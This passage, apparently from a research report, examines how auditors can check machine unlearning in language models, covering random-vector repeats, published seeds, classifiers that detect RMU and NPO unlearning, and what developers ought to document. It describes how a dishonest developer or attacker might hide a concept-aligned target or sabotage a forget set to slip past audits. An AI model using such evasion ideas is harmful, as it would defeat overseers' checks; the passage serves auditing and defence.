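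An auditor who has no list of behaviours to check can add the recovered direction to the base model's activations while it runs and see which behaviours change. The auditor still needs behavioural tests, but can increase the strength of the added direction until a faint side effect becomes visible.

Developers who use a random vector could make it easy to verify by publishing the seed, the number from which a program generates the vector. A dishonest developer might try many seeds to find a vector close to a chosen concept, but this would be nearly useless in high dimensions. If the program draws uniformly from all directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of a million vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the concept. The auditor would still have to confirm that the recovered direction matches the one generated from the published seed.

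### Repeating the run with random vectors

A change in behaviour after unlearning may be an ordinary side effect of the method. To check, the auditor can repeat the run with several random vectors and see whether the released model's scores fall outside the range of the repeats. One repeat is not enough, because results can vary widely, as they did between the two random-vector runs on Mistral-7B. With 19 repeats, a released model that also used a random vector would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all of them on a given test. Across 17 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 58 per cent, so the auditor should confirm any suspicious result with new prompts.

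The repeats take little compute, at 500 update steps each, but the auditor needs the base model, both sets of texts and the training settings. Repeats with the same forget set would reproduce any damage that set causes, so a model unlearned on sabotaged texts could look normal beside them. Only a run with an independently compiled forget set would reveal the sabotage.

### Detecting that unlearning took place

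Outsiders without the base model's weights have fewer options. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals, using either the models' text output or their activations just before the final scores. They tested RMU and NPO on four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

A text classifier detected NPO easily, with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy on Zephyr-7B even for questions unrelated to the forgotten topic. RMU was harder to detect, and on MMLU questions the text classifier was 96 per cent accurate for Yi-34B but only 54 per cent for Zephyr-7B, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that used activations was more than 98 per cent accurate on all four models when it was trained and tested on the same model.

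The classifiers transferred unevenly between models. The one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was only 49 to 58 per cent accurate on the other three models. Those trained on the other models did much better, though two of them were only 75 per cent accurate on Llama-3.1-8B.

RMU also changed how Zephyr-7B processed text far from the forget set. It slightly shifted the layer-7 activations for answers to MMLU questions, along the direction in which those activations varied most. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the shift pointed along RMU's target vector.

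Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning doesn't show an auditor what side effects followed. If a company advertises its unlearning, detection only confirms what it has already disclosed, and the classifier can't tell whether the target was random or stood for a concept. Detection could expose unlearning that a developer had kept quiet about, or a false claim of unlearning. Chen and colleagues regard detectability as a weakness, since attackers can use it to choose models whose forgotten knowledge is worth trying to recover.

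### What the developer should write down

Dang and colleagues recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept, and have them reviewed before deployment. This would help most against accidents and careless use of other people's material, but would do little against a dishonest developer, who could report the target concept as "random", unless the reviewer also received the weights needed to check.

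*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites work suggesting that inspecting a submitted forget set may not be enough to rule out a stealthy attack. It proposes that the requester supply only a minimal description of what the model should forget, and that the provider compile the forget set. This removes the easiest way for an outsider to tamper with the texts, but everyone then has to trust the provider's choices.

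An audit also needs more than the name of the target concept. For example, the vector labelled "refusal" in *Beyond forgetting* stands for harmfulness. A useful record would include the vector, the texts used to compute it, the layer, the coefficient, the retain weight and the exact version of the base model, so that somebody else could repeat the run.
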